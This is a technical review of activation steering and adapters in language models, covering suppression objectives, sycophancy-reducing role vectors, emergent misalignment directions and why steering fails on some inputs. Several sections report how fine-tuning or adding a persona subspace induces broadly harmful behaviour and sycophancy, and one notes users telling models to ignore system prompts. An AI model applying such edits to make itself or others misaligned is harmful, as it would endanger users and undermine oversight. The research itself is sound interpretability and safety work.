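Subtracting an adapter can improve performance. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) searched for the best coefficients for four adapters combined in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The best coefficient was m = 1 for three of them and m = −0.5 for the mathematics adapter. The search used only 200 examples, so the exact value is uncertain.

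### Training an edit for both directions

RePS, the preference objective of Wu, Yu and colleagues, trains for promotion and suppression together. Let y be the ordinary response to an instruction x, y_c the response that contains the concept, and |y| the number of tokens in y. The first part of the objective rewards the response with the concept while the edit is on:

Δ₊ = (β₊ / |y_c|) log p(y_c | x, edit added) − (1 / |y|) log p(y | x, edit added)

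The second part rewards the ordinary response while the edit acts in reverse:

Δ₋ = (β₋ / |y|) log p(y | x, edit reversed) − (1 / |y_c|) log p(y_c | x, edit reversed)

The loss is −log σ(Δ₊) − log σ(Δ₋), so training widens both gaps. β₊ is the larger of 1 and log p(y | x) − log p(y_c | x), computed with the unedited model. It gives more weight to the response with the concept when the unedited model assigns it a low probability. β₋ does the same for the ordinary response.

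For a LoRA, "reversed" means a randomly chosen negative m. For a steering vector, training instead removes the part of the stream that points along v:

h → h − [ReLU(h·v) / ‖v‖²] v

If v = (3, 0) and h = (2, 6), then h·v is 6 and ‖v‖² is 9, so this subtracts two thirds of v and leaves (0, 6). If h is (−1, 6), it is unchanged, because h·v is negative. Training therefore teaches the vector to remove the concept when it is present, without pushing towards an opposite. An earlier objective, BiPO, treated the two directions as symmetric, and its vectors scored far lower at introducing concepts.

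In the suppression tests, however, Wu, Yu and colleagues applied the vectors with ordinary negative coefficients. They rewrote the prompts to draw out the concept and scored the answers as in AxBench, but with the concept rating reversed so that 2 means the concept is absent. A damaged model would still score badly:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
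|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.397 | 1.396 | 1.447 | 1.431 | 1.297 | 1.258 |
| Vector, standard loss | 1.211 | 0.936 | 1.154 | 0.862 | 0.912 | 0.940 |
| Vector, RePS | 1.205 | 0.929 | 1.100 | 0.834 | 1.035 | 1.031 |

Telling the model to avoid the concept worked best in every case. RePS beat the standard loss only on the two larger models, so the extra suppression objective seems to have added little on the smaller ones.

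Vectors, which a user can't switch off, did better than system prompts when users told the model to ignore its system prompt. On 20 rules with fixed checks, a RePS vector scored 0.870 in Gemma-3-12B, against 0.427 for a system prompt in the usual place before the user's message. In the 27B model, the scores were 0.734 and 0.275.

The RePS paper trains LoRAs at negative coefficients but reports suppression results only for vectors. *Steerable by Design* (2026) gives some evidence on LoRAs. It found that reversing a positive vector or LoRA suppressed concepts more strongly than building a new edit from negative examples. The study also generates steering edits from written descriptions. A negative description steered the model more strongly towards the concept it was supposed to avoid, probably because the description still mentioned it.

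### Reducing sycophancy with critical roles

Steering towards something else can also reduce sycophancy. *Playing Devil's Advocate*, published in May 2026, uses ready-made vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge. Each is the model's average activation while playing the role minus its average as the default assistant, scaled to length 1. The vectors were made without examples of sycophancy, though the researchers used such examples to choose the coefficient m.

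They compared the role vectors with a difference of means built from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers. The test had 300 philosophy questions in which the user states an opinion and the model picks between two answers. The table shows the change in the log-odds of the agreeing answer:

| Vector | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy vector, negative m | −0.88 | −1.97 |
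| Skeptic, positive m | −0.71 | −1.82 |
| Devil's Advocate, positive m | −0.52 | −2.27 |
| Judge, positive m | −0.56 | −1.70 |
| Random vectors, positive m | −0.15 | −0.76 |
| Random vectors, negative m | −0.22 | −1.10 |

On average, the three critical roles had 68% of the sycophancy vector's effect in Gemma and 98% in Qwen. The Gemma result is more convincing because random vectors also reduced sycophancy in Qwen, by widely varying amounts. Part of every effect in Qwen may therefore come from simply disturbing the model.

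The role vectors were nearly orthogonal to the sycophancy vector, so they weren't just copies of it. They could still work through the same mechanism, because later layers could turn both kinds of vector into the same change.

*Playing Devil's Advocate* tested for inversion by giving Qwen eight true and eight false factual claims. When steered with the Skeptic, Judge or sycophancy vector, Qwen gave the correct fact in all 16 cases. With the Devil's Advocate vector it did so in 13, and the other three answers were unclear. An earlier version of the paper's abstract reported that the sycophancy vector, but not the role vectors, reduced accuracy when the user was right. That difference disappeared when an AI reviewer reread the answers. The original scoring relied on keywords and had marked an explicit agreement that 2 + 2 = 4 as hedging. Steering against sycophancy therefore does not inevitably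 produce the forced contrarianism seen in Llama, though 16 simple claims are a small test.

Steering towards agreeable roles did not produce a matching increase in sycophancy. In Gemma, the Peacekeeper, Pacifist and Collaborator vectors changed the log-odds by an average of only 0.03. Qwen was a poor test because it already agreed with the user 84% of the time, and the Pacifist vector made it repeat itself.

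The sign of a role vector's coefficient can also be misleading. Steering towards the Scientist and Contrarian roles reduced sycophancy in Gemma, whereas steering away from them reduced it in Qwen. Random vectors also reduce sycophancy in Qwen, so this result doesn't show that its Contrarian vector represents agreement.

### Why the two directions differ

Some asymmetry comes only from measuring rates instead of log-odds. At a starting rate of 84%, adding 1.5 to the log-odds raises the rate by 12 points, while subtracting 1.5 lowers it by 30.

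Positive and negative coefficients still differ in their effects. In an adapter that covers several layers, the terms in m² keep their sign when m changes sign, and the validity-decay formula of Xu and colleagues has separate parameters for positive and negative coefficients. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found, for six personas in two models, that text lost coherence at smaller coefficients, and more steeply, when steering amplified a trait than when it suppressed one. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that steering towards English was easier than steering away from it in all eight model-language pairs with English-centred models.

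Both results could mean that a model is easier to move towards what it usually does, such as replying neutrally or in English. The sycophancy results fit this idea less well, because the critical roles moved both models away from their usual agreement and had a larger effect than the agreeable roles.

Side effects can also depend on the coefficient's sign. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* found that some weak positive edits slightly improved MMLU accuracy in Gemma-2-2B. Reversing those edits removed the gain or turned it into a loss, so the gain didn't come from just any small disturbance.

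A negative coefficient often only weakens the behaviour. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) subtracted a feature for checking an answer from several perspectives, and such checks fell from 13 to 9 per response. The outcome can also vary by property within one model. In *Automated Neuron Labelling Enables Generative Steering and Interpretability in Protein Language Models* (2025), negative steering reversed the effect on how water-repellent the generated proteins were, but had no clear effect on their predicted stability. Negative steering made the proteins heavier whether it was applied to the neurons for low molecular weight or to those for high molecular weight.

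In *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, Noël found that a single weight matrix mediated sycophancy in ten of eleven open models. Shrinking the matrix's strongest direction reduced sycophancy, and amplifying that direction induced it. This edit rescales something the model already computes, so weakening it doesn't require subtracting an outside vector.

### Suppressing a concept without promoting its opposite

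Subtraction also raises the probability of any token that the edit had made less likely. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) shows that such tokens can dominate the output even when they aren't meaningfully related to the concept. Its remedy is to use a ReLU to subtract the concept's contribution only from the logits that the concept raises.

The four-word example from earlier shows the difference. The sycophancy vector there raised the logits of "Absolutely" and "Yes" by 2 and 1 per unit of m, left "The" unchanged and lowered "No" by 1:

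| Setting | "Absolutely" | "Yes" | "The" | "No" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| m = −1 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| m = −3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| m = −3, with the ReLU | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

At m = −3, the model begins nearly every reply with "No", whether or not the user is right. With the ReLU, it rarely begins with an agreeing word, but "The" and "No" remain equally likely. The ReLU prevents inversion, but it may still suppress "Yes" when the user is right.

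## What steering shows about how behaviours are represented

Researchers often justify steering by the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction in its activations. The hypothesis combines three claims, and each could be true without the others:

- A linear classifier can read the concept from the activations.
- Adding a direction to the activations changes the concept in the output.
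- Each activation is a sum of concept directions, multiplied by how strongly each concept is present.

A common version adds that unrelated concepts have orthogonal directions, at least under a suitable measure of angle, so that steering one concept does not change the others.

Successful steering directly supports only the claim that adding a direction changes behaviour. A direction can predict a concept well and still be nearly useless for steering at a single layer, as with the emotion classifiers of Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues. The claim that activations are sums of directions is much stronger than the claims about prediction and steering, because it describes the whole activation, while a steering experiment tests one direction at a time.

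### Many directions can have the same effect

Even when steering works, the model may not normally use the added direction. In the two-dimensional example, the classifier had weights (0.5, −0.75), so the sycophancy vector (3, 0) added 1.5 to the log-odds per unit of m. The vector (0, −2) also adds 1.5, although it is orthogonal to the sycophancy vector. So does (6, 2), because it differs from (3, 0) by (3, 2), which doesn't change the log-odds. With thousands of dimensions, thousands of independent directions have no effect on a single classifier's output.

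*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found the same problem in two real models. Across five traits, vectors with clearly different directions produced equivalent behaviour, and neither new prompts nor other ways of extracting the vectors identified a correct one. Similarly, critical-role vectors reduced sycophancy despite being nearly orthogonal to the sycophancy vector.

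Removing a direction is a better test of whether the model uses it. The usual method is projection:

h → h − [(h·v) / ‖v‖²] v

Projecting out v sets the part of the residual stream along v to zero. The behaviour should weaken if it depends on that part. The result can still be misleading, because the model may carry the same information in other directions, or the projection may damage something else that the behaviour needs.

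### What narrow fine-tuning adds to the activations

Fine-tuning offers another way to find directions, since training changes the activations without a researcher choosing how. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models, each fine-tuned on something narrow, such as risky financial advice or false facts about baking cakes. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 samples of unrelated text, took the difference between their activations at the middle layer, and averaged it separately for each of the first five tokens.

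These averages revealed the subject of the training, even though they were taken over unrelated text. Adding them to the fine-tuned model, with the largest m that kept its output coherent, made it write text like its training data. For example, the model trained on financial advice recommended high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

The researchers then gave an agent based on GPT-5 the steered answers and the tokens most closely associated with the differences. After sending five prompts to both versions of a model, the agent identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. The best agent without this information did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. Details were harder to recover, and the first agent scored at least 4 out of 5 for only 30% of the models.

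The shift also affects the model's predictions. When Minder and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned model's component along the average difference with the original model's, the fine-tuned model predicted its training data less well. Two of the three models they tested became better at predicting ordinary text. They suspect a form of overfitting, since adding the same cake-related vector everywhere lowers the loss if every training example is about cakes.

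Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the trace considerably, even with only one sample of ordinary text for every ten training examples. With equal amounts, the agent's average grade never exceeded 2 out of 5. Mixing also made the models learn the false facts less well, though mostly in one of the three models. Chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

A fixed vector is a natural solution when the data for narrow fine-tuning have one constant theme, so finding such a vector is only weak evidence that the model represents more varied behaviours in the same way.

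### When an adapter reduces to a vector

A rank-1 adapter resembles a steering vector partly because it can add only one direction to the output of the matrix it edits. *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* proves that, in a simplified model with linear attention, rank-1 edits to the value or output matrices shift the residual stream along a single direction. Edits to the query and key matrices instead change which tokens the model attends to. The single-layer adapters of Wang, Engels and colleagues had rank 64, but they also acted almost entirely along one line.

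Adapters that cover a whole model reduce to vectors less often. In a small experiment, a researcher trained 20 rank-2 LoRAs, each covering all 48 layers of Qwen1.5-14B. The loss rewarded answers unlike the original model's but didn't specify a behaviour. The researcher extracted a vector from each LoRA by averaging activation differences, and a judging model described how the LoRA and the vector each changed the answers. The descriptions matched well for five of the 20. Three of these five vectors had a clear meaning: asking follow-up questions, preaching and showing empathy. Another seemed to add a third character to the conversation, but at negative m it produced alliterative, poetic text.

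The count of five depends on the cutoff, because the similarity scores ranged only from about 0.71 to 0.86. One LoRA made the model rude almost everywhere and scored 0.80, yet its vector could not reproduce the rudeness.

*Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (Ward, Riechers and Shai, 2025) reports that a rank-1 LoRA recovered most of the gains from reasoning training in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. This doesn't show that reasoning is a single direction, because a rank-1 LoRA has a separate direction for every matrix it edits, and the amount it adds depends on the input.

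Wen, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Direction or Magnitude?*, separated an adapter's directions from their strengths. They trained a rank-1 LoRA with 2,523,136 parameters on commonsense reasoning in Qwen2.5-7B. They then froze its direction in each weight matrix and learned one new coefficient per matrix, 196 in total. Average accuracy was 88.7% with the new coefficients, compared with 88.5% for the original LoRA. This result is less surprising given that training had already found the directions and that one setting of the 196 coefficients reproduces the original LoRA exactly.

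Their main method is more informative because it doesn't need a trained LoRA. It takes the strongest directions in the model's activations on the task, pairs them with random output directions, and trains only the coefficients. With about 200,000 coefficients it also reached 88.5%, so the LoRA's learned output directions were not essential. However, scores on this test barely differ between methods. Full fine-tuning scored 88.7%, and six other methods scored between 88.0% and 88.8%. Accuracy on commonsense questions may also be a poor guide to traits like sycophancy.

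### Directions for broad misalignment

Emergent misalignment, in which training on something like bad medical advice makes a model harmful in unrelated areas, might well be represented by a single direction, since even very small adapters can cause it. *Emergent misalignment on a budget* produced it in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct with LoRAs on a single layer, but vectors extracted from those LoRAs only partly reproduced it.

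*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) ties one outcome of a coin toss to a harmless task and the other to a harmful one, and measures how much more probability the model gives to the harmless outcome. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the gap was 0.62. Rank-1 misalignment adapters lowered it to between 0.28 and 0.30, and rank-32 adapters to 0.11. The two groups of adapters also edit different matrices and use different LoRA alphas, so rank may not explain the difference.

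Removing a direction can nearly eliminate the misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, describes experiments from 2025 in which Soligo and colleagues took a difference-of-means direction from a misaligned model. Projecting it out at every layer cut the rate of misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%, and projecting it out at one layer cut the rate to 4%. Removing the same direction reduced misalignment by 90% and 78% in models trained on other data.

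This direction, however, was almost orthogonal to a rank-1 adapter's update. Their cosine similarity was only 0.04, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are orthogonal. The changes they caused in later layers were more alike, with a cosine similarity of 0.42 by layer 40. A vector and an adapter can therefore produce similar behaviour even if they start out almost orthogonal.

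Nadaf's own experiments use a subspace, meaning a small set of directions, taken from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. The model processed the same answers after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the speaker as cautious. The main differences in activations between the two prompts gave four directions for each of four subject areas, and these overlapped across subjects far more than expected by chance.

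| Experiment | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Same, projecting out the subspace during training | 0.0% |
| Same, projecting out a random subspace | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, adding the subspace at rising m | 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8%, 45.4% |

Adding a random vector of the same length caused no misalignment. At still larger m, the measured rate fell because most of the text became incoherent. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* likewise found the most severe misalignment at moderate strengths.

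These results show that the subspace can cause misalignment and that blocking it prevents misalignment from forming. They don't show that a misaligned model's behaviour depends only on this subspace. When Nadaf projected the subspace out of a model that was already misaligned, only 36% of the misalignment disappeared. The rest may depend on other directions, or the projection may have been too weak, since it acted at only three layers. The 2025 experiments probably removed more because their direction came from a misaligned model and they projected it out at every layer.

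Blocking the subspace during training also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice. Nadaf did not test whether that model could still portray a reckless character on request, so the projection may have removed its ability to represent such characters at all. Keeping the subspace out of the weight updates had no effect, with 26.6% misaligned answers against 26.7%. Like the cosine of 0.04, this suggests that training writes different directions into the weights from those that matter in the activations.

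Other experiments cast doubt on a universal misalignment direction. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) extracted directions from OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct after training it on different datasets. The directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, compared with −0.04 for bad medical advice and insecure code. Projecting the insecure-code direction out of the model trained on bad medical advice made that model more misaligned. The format of the data accounts for part of the difference. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, rewriting the medical advice as code gave a direction with a cosine similarity of only 0.46 to the original.

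Li and colleagues also found that the harm was greatest on prompts that resembled the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the distance between a prompt and the training data, measured in the original model's activations, had an average rank correlation of −0.73 with how evil the fine-tuned model's answers were. They averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and picked the best layer, which both make the correlation look stronger. Still, prompting a model to be evil produced no such pattern, so fine-tuning seems to have a more local effect than switching on an evil persona.

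### Persona directions during pretraining

If fine-tuning uses directions that already exist, those directions must come from earlier training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for them in 17 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B from pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. They computed difference-of-means vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour.

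Vectors that steered the model appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may have existed earlier, because the method can find them only once the model can write coherent examples of a trait. The vector for evil reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour barely worked even at the end of pretraining.

Vectors from early in pretraining also steered the finished chat model, which is good evidence that chat training doesn't create these directions from scratch. But the directions did change during pretraining, and the earliest vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with those from the end. An early vector scaled to the same length as a final one therefore contains about 30% of the final vector, and that component alone might explain why it works. Consistent with this, later vectors generally had a larger effect on the chat model.

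The results were similar in Apertus-8B, where the earliest available version came 1.4% of the way through pretraining. The only exception was the evil vectors, which had almost no effect on the chat version when they came from versions trained on fewer than 13 trillion tokens.

### The cylindrical hypothesis

A space with d dimensions has at most d orthogonal directions. If a model represents more concepts than that, some of their directions must overlap, and strengthening one concept will affect others. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (2026) uses this overlap to explain emergent misalignment. It reports that sparse-autoencoder features tied to harmful training data lie closer to features for harmful behaviour than features from harmless data do. Removing the training samples nearest to toxic features reduced misalignment by 34.5%.

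Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, use overlap to explain why steering works unevenly. They keep the idea of linear concept directions but drop the requirement that unrelated ones be orthogonal. For one input, let r represent the model's usual output and r_c a fluent output that shows the target concept. The difference is a sum of contributions from n concepts:

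r_c − r = v_1 + v_2 + … + v_n

The line along this difference is the input's axis. Each contribution has a part along the axis and a sideways part, and the sideways parts must cancel because the total lies on the axis. For example, a difference of (3, 0) could be the sum of (2, 1) for sycophancy and (1, −1) for apologising.

A steering vector is an average over many inputs, so it usually points slightly away from the axis for any particular input. If that axis is horizontal, the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) are off by the same angle, but the first leans towards sycophancy and the second towards apologising. With more dimensions, a vector can be off in many directions, which Gao and colleagues summarise by a plane at right angles to the axis, giving the cylinder. The part of the vector that lies in this plane helps the concept appear in some sectors and delays or suppresses it in others.

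Under the cylindrical hypothesis, two vectors at the same angle to the axis can differ in how well they work, and the better one can vary between inputs. If only the axis mattered, they would work equally well. Under the manifold hypothesis of Xu and colleagues, by contrast, steering fails because activations leave the region they normally occupy.

Gao and colleagues looked for this structure by optimising steering vectors for individual inputs at 20 different lengths. They took the main direction of these vectors as the axis and the next two as the plane, then tried 30 directions around the axis. The concept appeared earlier in some sectors than in others, and those sectors stayed in much the same place along the axis. This fits the hypothesis but is a weak test, since almost any smooth response would be better on one side of a line than on the other.

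They then tested three predictions, using 100 AxBench concepts in Gemma-2B-IT and Llama2-7B-Chat. One was that with a larger sideways part, the concept appears and the text breaks down at a smaller m. When they shrank the sideways part of difference-of-means vectors, both happened at a larger m, as predicted. But this also shortened the vectors, and a shorter vector needs a larger m for both effects under almost any theory.

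Another prediction was that the strength of the response depends on the angle θ between the steering vector and the axis:

response ∝ ‖r_c − r‖^(p+q) sin^p θ cos^q θ

Here p and q are positive constants. Gao and colleagues searched over the exponents and found a single clear peak in the correlation, as they had predicted. But taken literally, the formula gives no response to a push straight along the axis (θ = 0), which the paper elsewhere describes as ideal.

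The last prediction was that inputs with similar difference vectors need not respond alike. The similarity of two inputs' difference vectors was almost uncorrelated (−0.034) with the gap between the coefficients at which the concept appeared. This fits the prediction, but noisy measurements could produce the same result.

The proof behind this prediction also has a gap. It assumes that the combined sideways part of the other concepts can be larger or smaller than that of the target concept, but the sideways parts cancel, so the two must be equal and opposite. The good side is then always the side the target concept leans towards. For a fixed concept direction, one could work out the good side from the difference vector, provided that the target concept contributes positively. Two inputs with the same difference vector would then have the same good side, so the hypothesis as stated doesn't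 explain why similar inputs should respond in opposite ways.

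## Inputs that respond weakly or the wrong way

A steering vector can work on average while pushing many individual inputs the wrong way. Suppose that a sycophancy vector acts on five conversations. For each one, we take the logit of the agreeing answer minus the logit of the honest answer:

| Conversation about | m = 0 | m = 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The course of the Nile | −1.0 | 1.5 | +2.5 |
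| A date in history | 0.5 | 2.5 | +2.0 |
| A chemical formula | −2.0 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| The capital of Australia | 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| The boiling point of water | −0.5 | −1.1 | −0.6 |
| Average | −0.4 | 0.6 | +1.0 |

The vector makes the model less sycophantic in two of the five conversations, even though average sycophancy rises by 1.0. The average alone is not enough to detect this, because it would be the same if every conversation had moved by 1.0.

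Let d_m(x) be this difference between the two answers' logits on input x, with coefficient m. The steering effect size on x is

E(x) = d_1(x) − d_0(x)

An input is anti-steerable if E(x) is negative, and the anti-steerable share is the fraction of inputs for which this holds, here 40%. Steerability summarises the response over a range of m. It is the slope of the straight line that best fits the average of d_m at m = −1.5, −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. These seven values add up to 0 and their squares add up to 7, so the slope is

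steerability = (1/7) Σ m × (average of d_m)

When both answers are single tokens, d_m is the log-odds between them. Within the linear range, steerability therefore estimates a in the additive formula, averaged over inputs. One can also fit a slope for each input and count how many are negative.

### The first measurements

Earlier studies had mostly reported average effects. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) introduced steerability and the term anti-steerable. They built difference-of-means vectors for 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a model's personality and opinions, and tested them in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. In several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on nearly half of the inputs. Some datasets split into two clusters of inputs, one where steering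 worked as intended and another where it had little effect or the opposite effect.

The answer labels were part of the cause. The researchers randomised whether the answer showing the behaviour was A or B, and Yes or No, so the vector should not have favoured any label. Yet the label often predicted how well steering worked on a question. Steering worked better on one dataset when the target answer was B, and on another when it was A. The labels explained much of the variation between inputs in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

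The same behaviours tended to be easy or hard to steer in both models, which suggests that steerability depends more on the dataset than on the model. Tan and colleagues also tested prompts with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors built on plain prompts usually still worked on these, though less well on average, especially in Qwen. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without the instructions. This is a problem because steering is often meant to produce behaviour that the model doesn't normally show.

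### Agreement between the training examples

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis posted in February 2026, Joschka Braun investigated why steering works reliably for some behaviours but not others. He used 36 of these datasets and Llama-2-7B-Chat, built each vector from 250 pairs of answers, and tested it on 500 other questions at m = 1. About a third of all inputs were anti-steerable, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% by dataset.

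Two properties of the training activations predicted reliability. One is directional agreement. If δ_i is the difference in activations for the ith pair, then v is the average of the δ_i, and agreement is the average cosine similarity between each δ_i and v. The other is how well v separates the two kinds of answer. After projecting every activation onto v, one calculates

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √(½ (σ₊² + σ₋²))

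where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average projections for answers with and without the behaviour, and σ₊ and σ₋ are the standard deviations. A large d′ means that the groups barely overlap. Across the 36 datasets, both properties had statistically significant rank correlations with steerability, average effect size and the anti-steerable share.

The lengths of the vectors show how much agreement among the δ_i varies across datasets. Because v is the average of the δ_i, their average projection onto v is ‖v‖, so dividing ‖v‖ by their average length gives their average cosine similarity with v, weighted by length. In the most steerable datasets, the δ_i were about twice as long as v, which implies a cosine of about 0.5, or a typical angle of about 60 degrees from v. In the least steerable datasets, they were more than four times as long, which implies a cosine below 0.25.

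In the earlier two-dimensional example, the differences (3, 1), (−1, 3) and (1, −3) have low agreement. Their average, (1, 0.33), has a cosine of 1 with the first difference and 0 with the other two. Adding it moves the first input in the intended direction but doesn't move the other two along their own differences.

Braun also built vectors from seven types of prompt, with and without instructions, worked examples and a ready-written answer. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities ranging from 0.07 to 0.86, but all seven types worked about equally well on average and mostly succeeded and failed on the same datasets. Braun concludes that better training data probably can't fix unreliability, because the cause lies in how the model represents the behaviour. An earlier paper on the same experiments, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun,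 Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), had not ruled out the training data as the cause.

Two of the thesis's results make explanations of this kind less certain. Adding instructions to the training prompts made the δ_i agree considerably more but did not make steering more reliable. Perhaps the instruction shifted every activation in the same way, which would raise agreement without improving the vector. Agreement is therefore useful for comparing datasets built in the same way, but raising it does not guarantee a better vector. Also, the same datasets tended to be hard to steer across prompt types, but the hard inputs varied much more. Across inputs, the effects of vectors from prompts with worked examples even correlated negatively with those of many other vectors. So at least some inputs are anti-steerable for one vector and steerable for another.

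### Predicting success from the output matrix

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, published in April, proposes a test that doesn't require steering anything. It uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as though the model ended there. The predictor is

A(layer) = share of prompts for which the highest-scoring token is already the correct answer

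Billa tested it on completions with two possible answers, such as whether a country is in Europe or Asia. For each of 24 such concepts, he compared the highest A at any layer with the largest increase that steering produced in the target word's probability. The rank correlation was between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models with up to 8 billion parameters.

Part of this correlation comes from concepts with an A near 0, which hardly respond to steering. Among concepts with an A above 0.1, the correlation was between 0.84 and 0.93 in three of the models, but only about 0.5 in the other two. On a less uniform set of tasks it was 0.18, which could easily be chance. The evidence better supports using the predictor to rule out concepts that are unlikely to respond than to rank the more promising ones.

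A was also useful for choosing the layer. In Gemma-2-2B, adding a vector that points from London to Paris at layer 22 made the model place Big Ben in Paris, while the same method at layer 13, the middle of the model, changed nothing. For factual concepts, A was 0 in roughly the first three quarters of the layers. Persona vectors can work in earlier layers, as those of Bigelow and colleagues did at layer 12 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy has no single correct next word, so A can't be applied to it directly.

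To find out why steering failed on particular prompts, Billa grouped the failures by their activations. The percentages are ranges over three sets of tasks:

| Failure type | Share of failures | What the activations look like |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | 30–90% | The activation has a negative projection onto the steering vector |
| Indistinguishable from success | 10–35% | They look like successes, and the correct word ranks second to fifth |
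| Chaotic | 10–27% | Small random changes have large effects on the output |
| Low engagement | about 10% | Neither random changes nor the concept register strongly |

The groups overlapped to some extent, so the boundaries between the types are only approximate.

### Missing knowledge or a poor vector?

Billa describes "wrong direction" as a problem with the model's knowledge, in which the model doesn't represent the concept for that prompt, so no steering vector could be expected to work. Alternatively, the model may represent the concept well enough, but the vector doesn't match it.

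A negative projection is weak evidence that the model lacks knowledge. It describes the activation before steering, whereas anti-steerability concerns the direction in which steering moves the output. Billa also steered prompts whose correct answer was not the target. In the geography tasks, the target was "Spanish", and the vector was the average activation on prompts with that answer minus the average on the rest. A prompt about the language of Germany may therefore have a negative projection because the model knows that the answer is German.

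Some evidence supports the knowledge explanation. At the best layer, A was between 0.47 and 0.95, depending on the task, on prompts that Gemma-2-2B answered correctly, and at most 0.17 on prompts it got wrong. But the best layers were close to the end of the model, where the logit lens is nearly the same calculation that produces the model's answer, so A could hardly be high when the answer was wrong.

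Two concepts that respond badly despite a fairly high A are also hard to interpret. For even and odd numbers, A was 0.27, but steering changed the target's probability by less than 0.01. The vector was clearly poor, since passing it through the output matrix ranked "odd" below more than 13,000 other tokens. The model may also not have known the answers. The two answers were about equally common, so always writing "even" would be right half the time, and an A of 0.27 is compatible with not knowing at all. If the model doesn't distinguish even from odd, the difference of means is mostly noise, which would explain why the vector was poor.

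The other concept is the choice between "he" and "she". The vector did point towards "she", and Billa attributes the small effect to a starting probability of about 0.4, which he says left little room for improvement. But steering has close to its largest effect on a probability that starts at 0.4. If the probability rose by 0.012, as Billa writes in the text, the log-odds shifted by only 0.05, so the vector must have been weak. But his table gives an increase of 0.151, in which case steering did not fail.

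The multiple-choice studies are more informative. Changing a label from A to B changed how inputs responded to steering, even though it doesn't change what a model knows about a behaviour. Missing knowledge also can't explain why an input responds correctly to one vector and wrongly to another. A poor vector therefore better explains a good part of anti-steerability, though missing knowledge may well account for many of Billa's factual failures. One could test this by looking only at prompts the model answers correctly without steering. If negative projections are just as common among those prompts, missing knowledge isn't the cause.

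### Why a larger m is not a remedy

For a small m, the change in the difference between the two logits is approximately

d_m(x) − d_0(x) ≈ m a(x), with a(x) = ∇d(h)·v

Here ∇d(h) is the gradient, the direction in the residual stream that raises d fastest. The later layers respond differently to different inputs, so a(x) varies and can be negative. It would be the same everywhere if the concept had the same linear readout on every input. Raising m multiplies every a(x) by the same number. If the response stayed linear, m = 3 would raise the average change in the table of five conversations to 3.0, but it would move the conversation about boiling water by −1.8 instead of −0.6. A negative m would correct the last two conversations and reverse the effect on the other three.

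A single m is also a compromise when every input moves the right way. Suppose that a(x) is 1.5 for all inputs and we want the behaviour to occur at least 90% of the time:

| Starting probability | m needed for 90% | Probability at m = 1.5 | Probability at m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.1 | 0.16 | 0.89 |
| 0.12 | 2.8 | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| 0.50 | 1.5 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 0.88 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

At m = 1.5, steering falls far short of the goal on the first input. At m = 4, it nearly reaches the goal there, but it pushes the last input about 30 times as hard as needed, and the generated text gets worse. The two-step rule from Taimeskhanov and colleagues gives one m for all prompts. They leave rules that adapt to the prompt for future work, and others have since proposed several.

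### Switching steering on and off

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, started from the problem that a refusal vector makes a model refuse everything. With the vector added, a small Qwen model declined to name two countries that use the euro. Their method, CAST, adds a gate:

h → h + f(s) m v, with f(s) = 1 if s > θ and 0 otherwise

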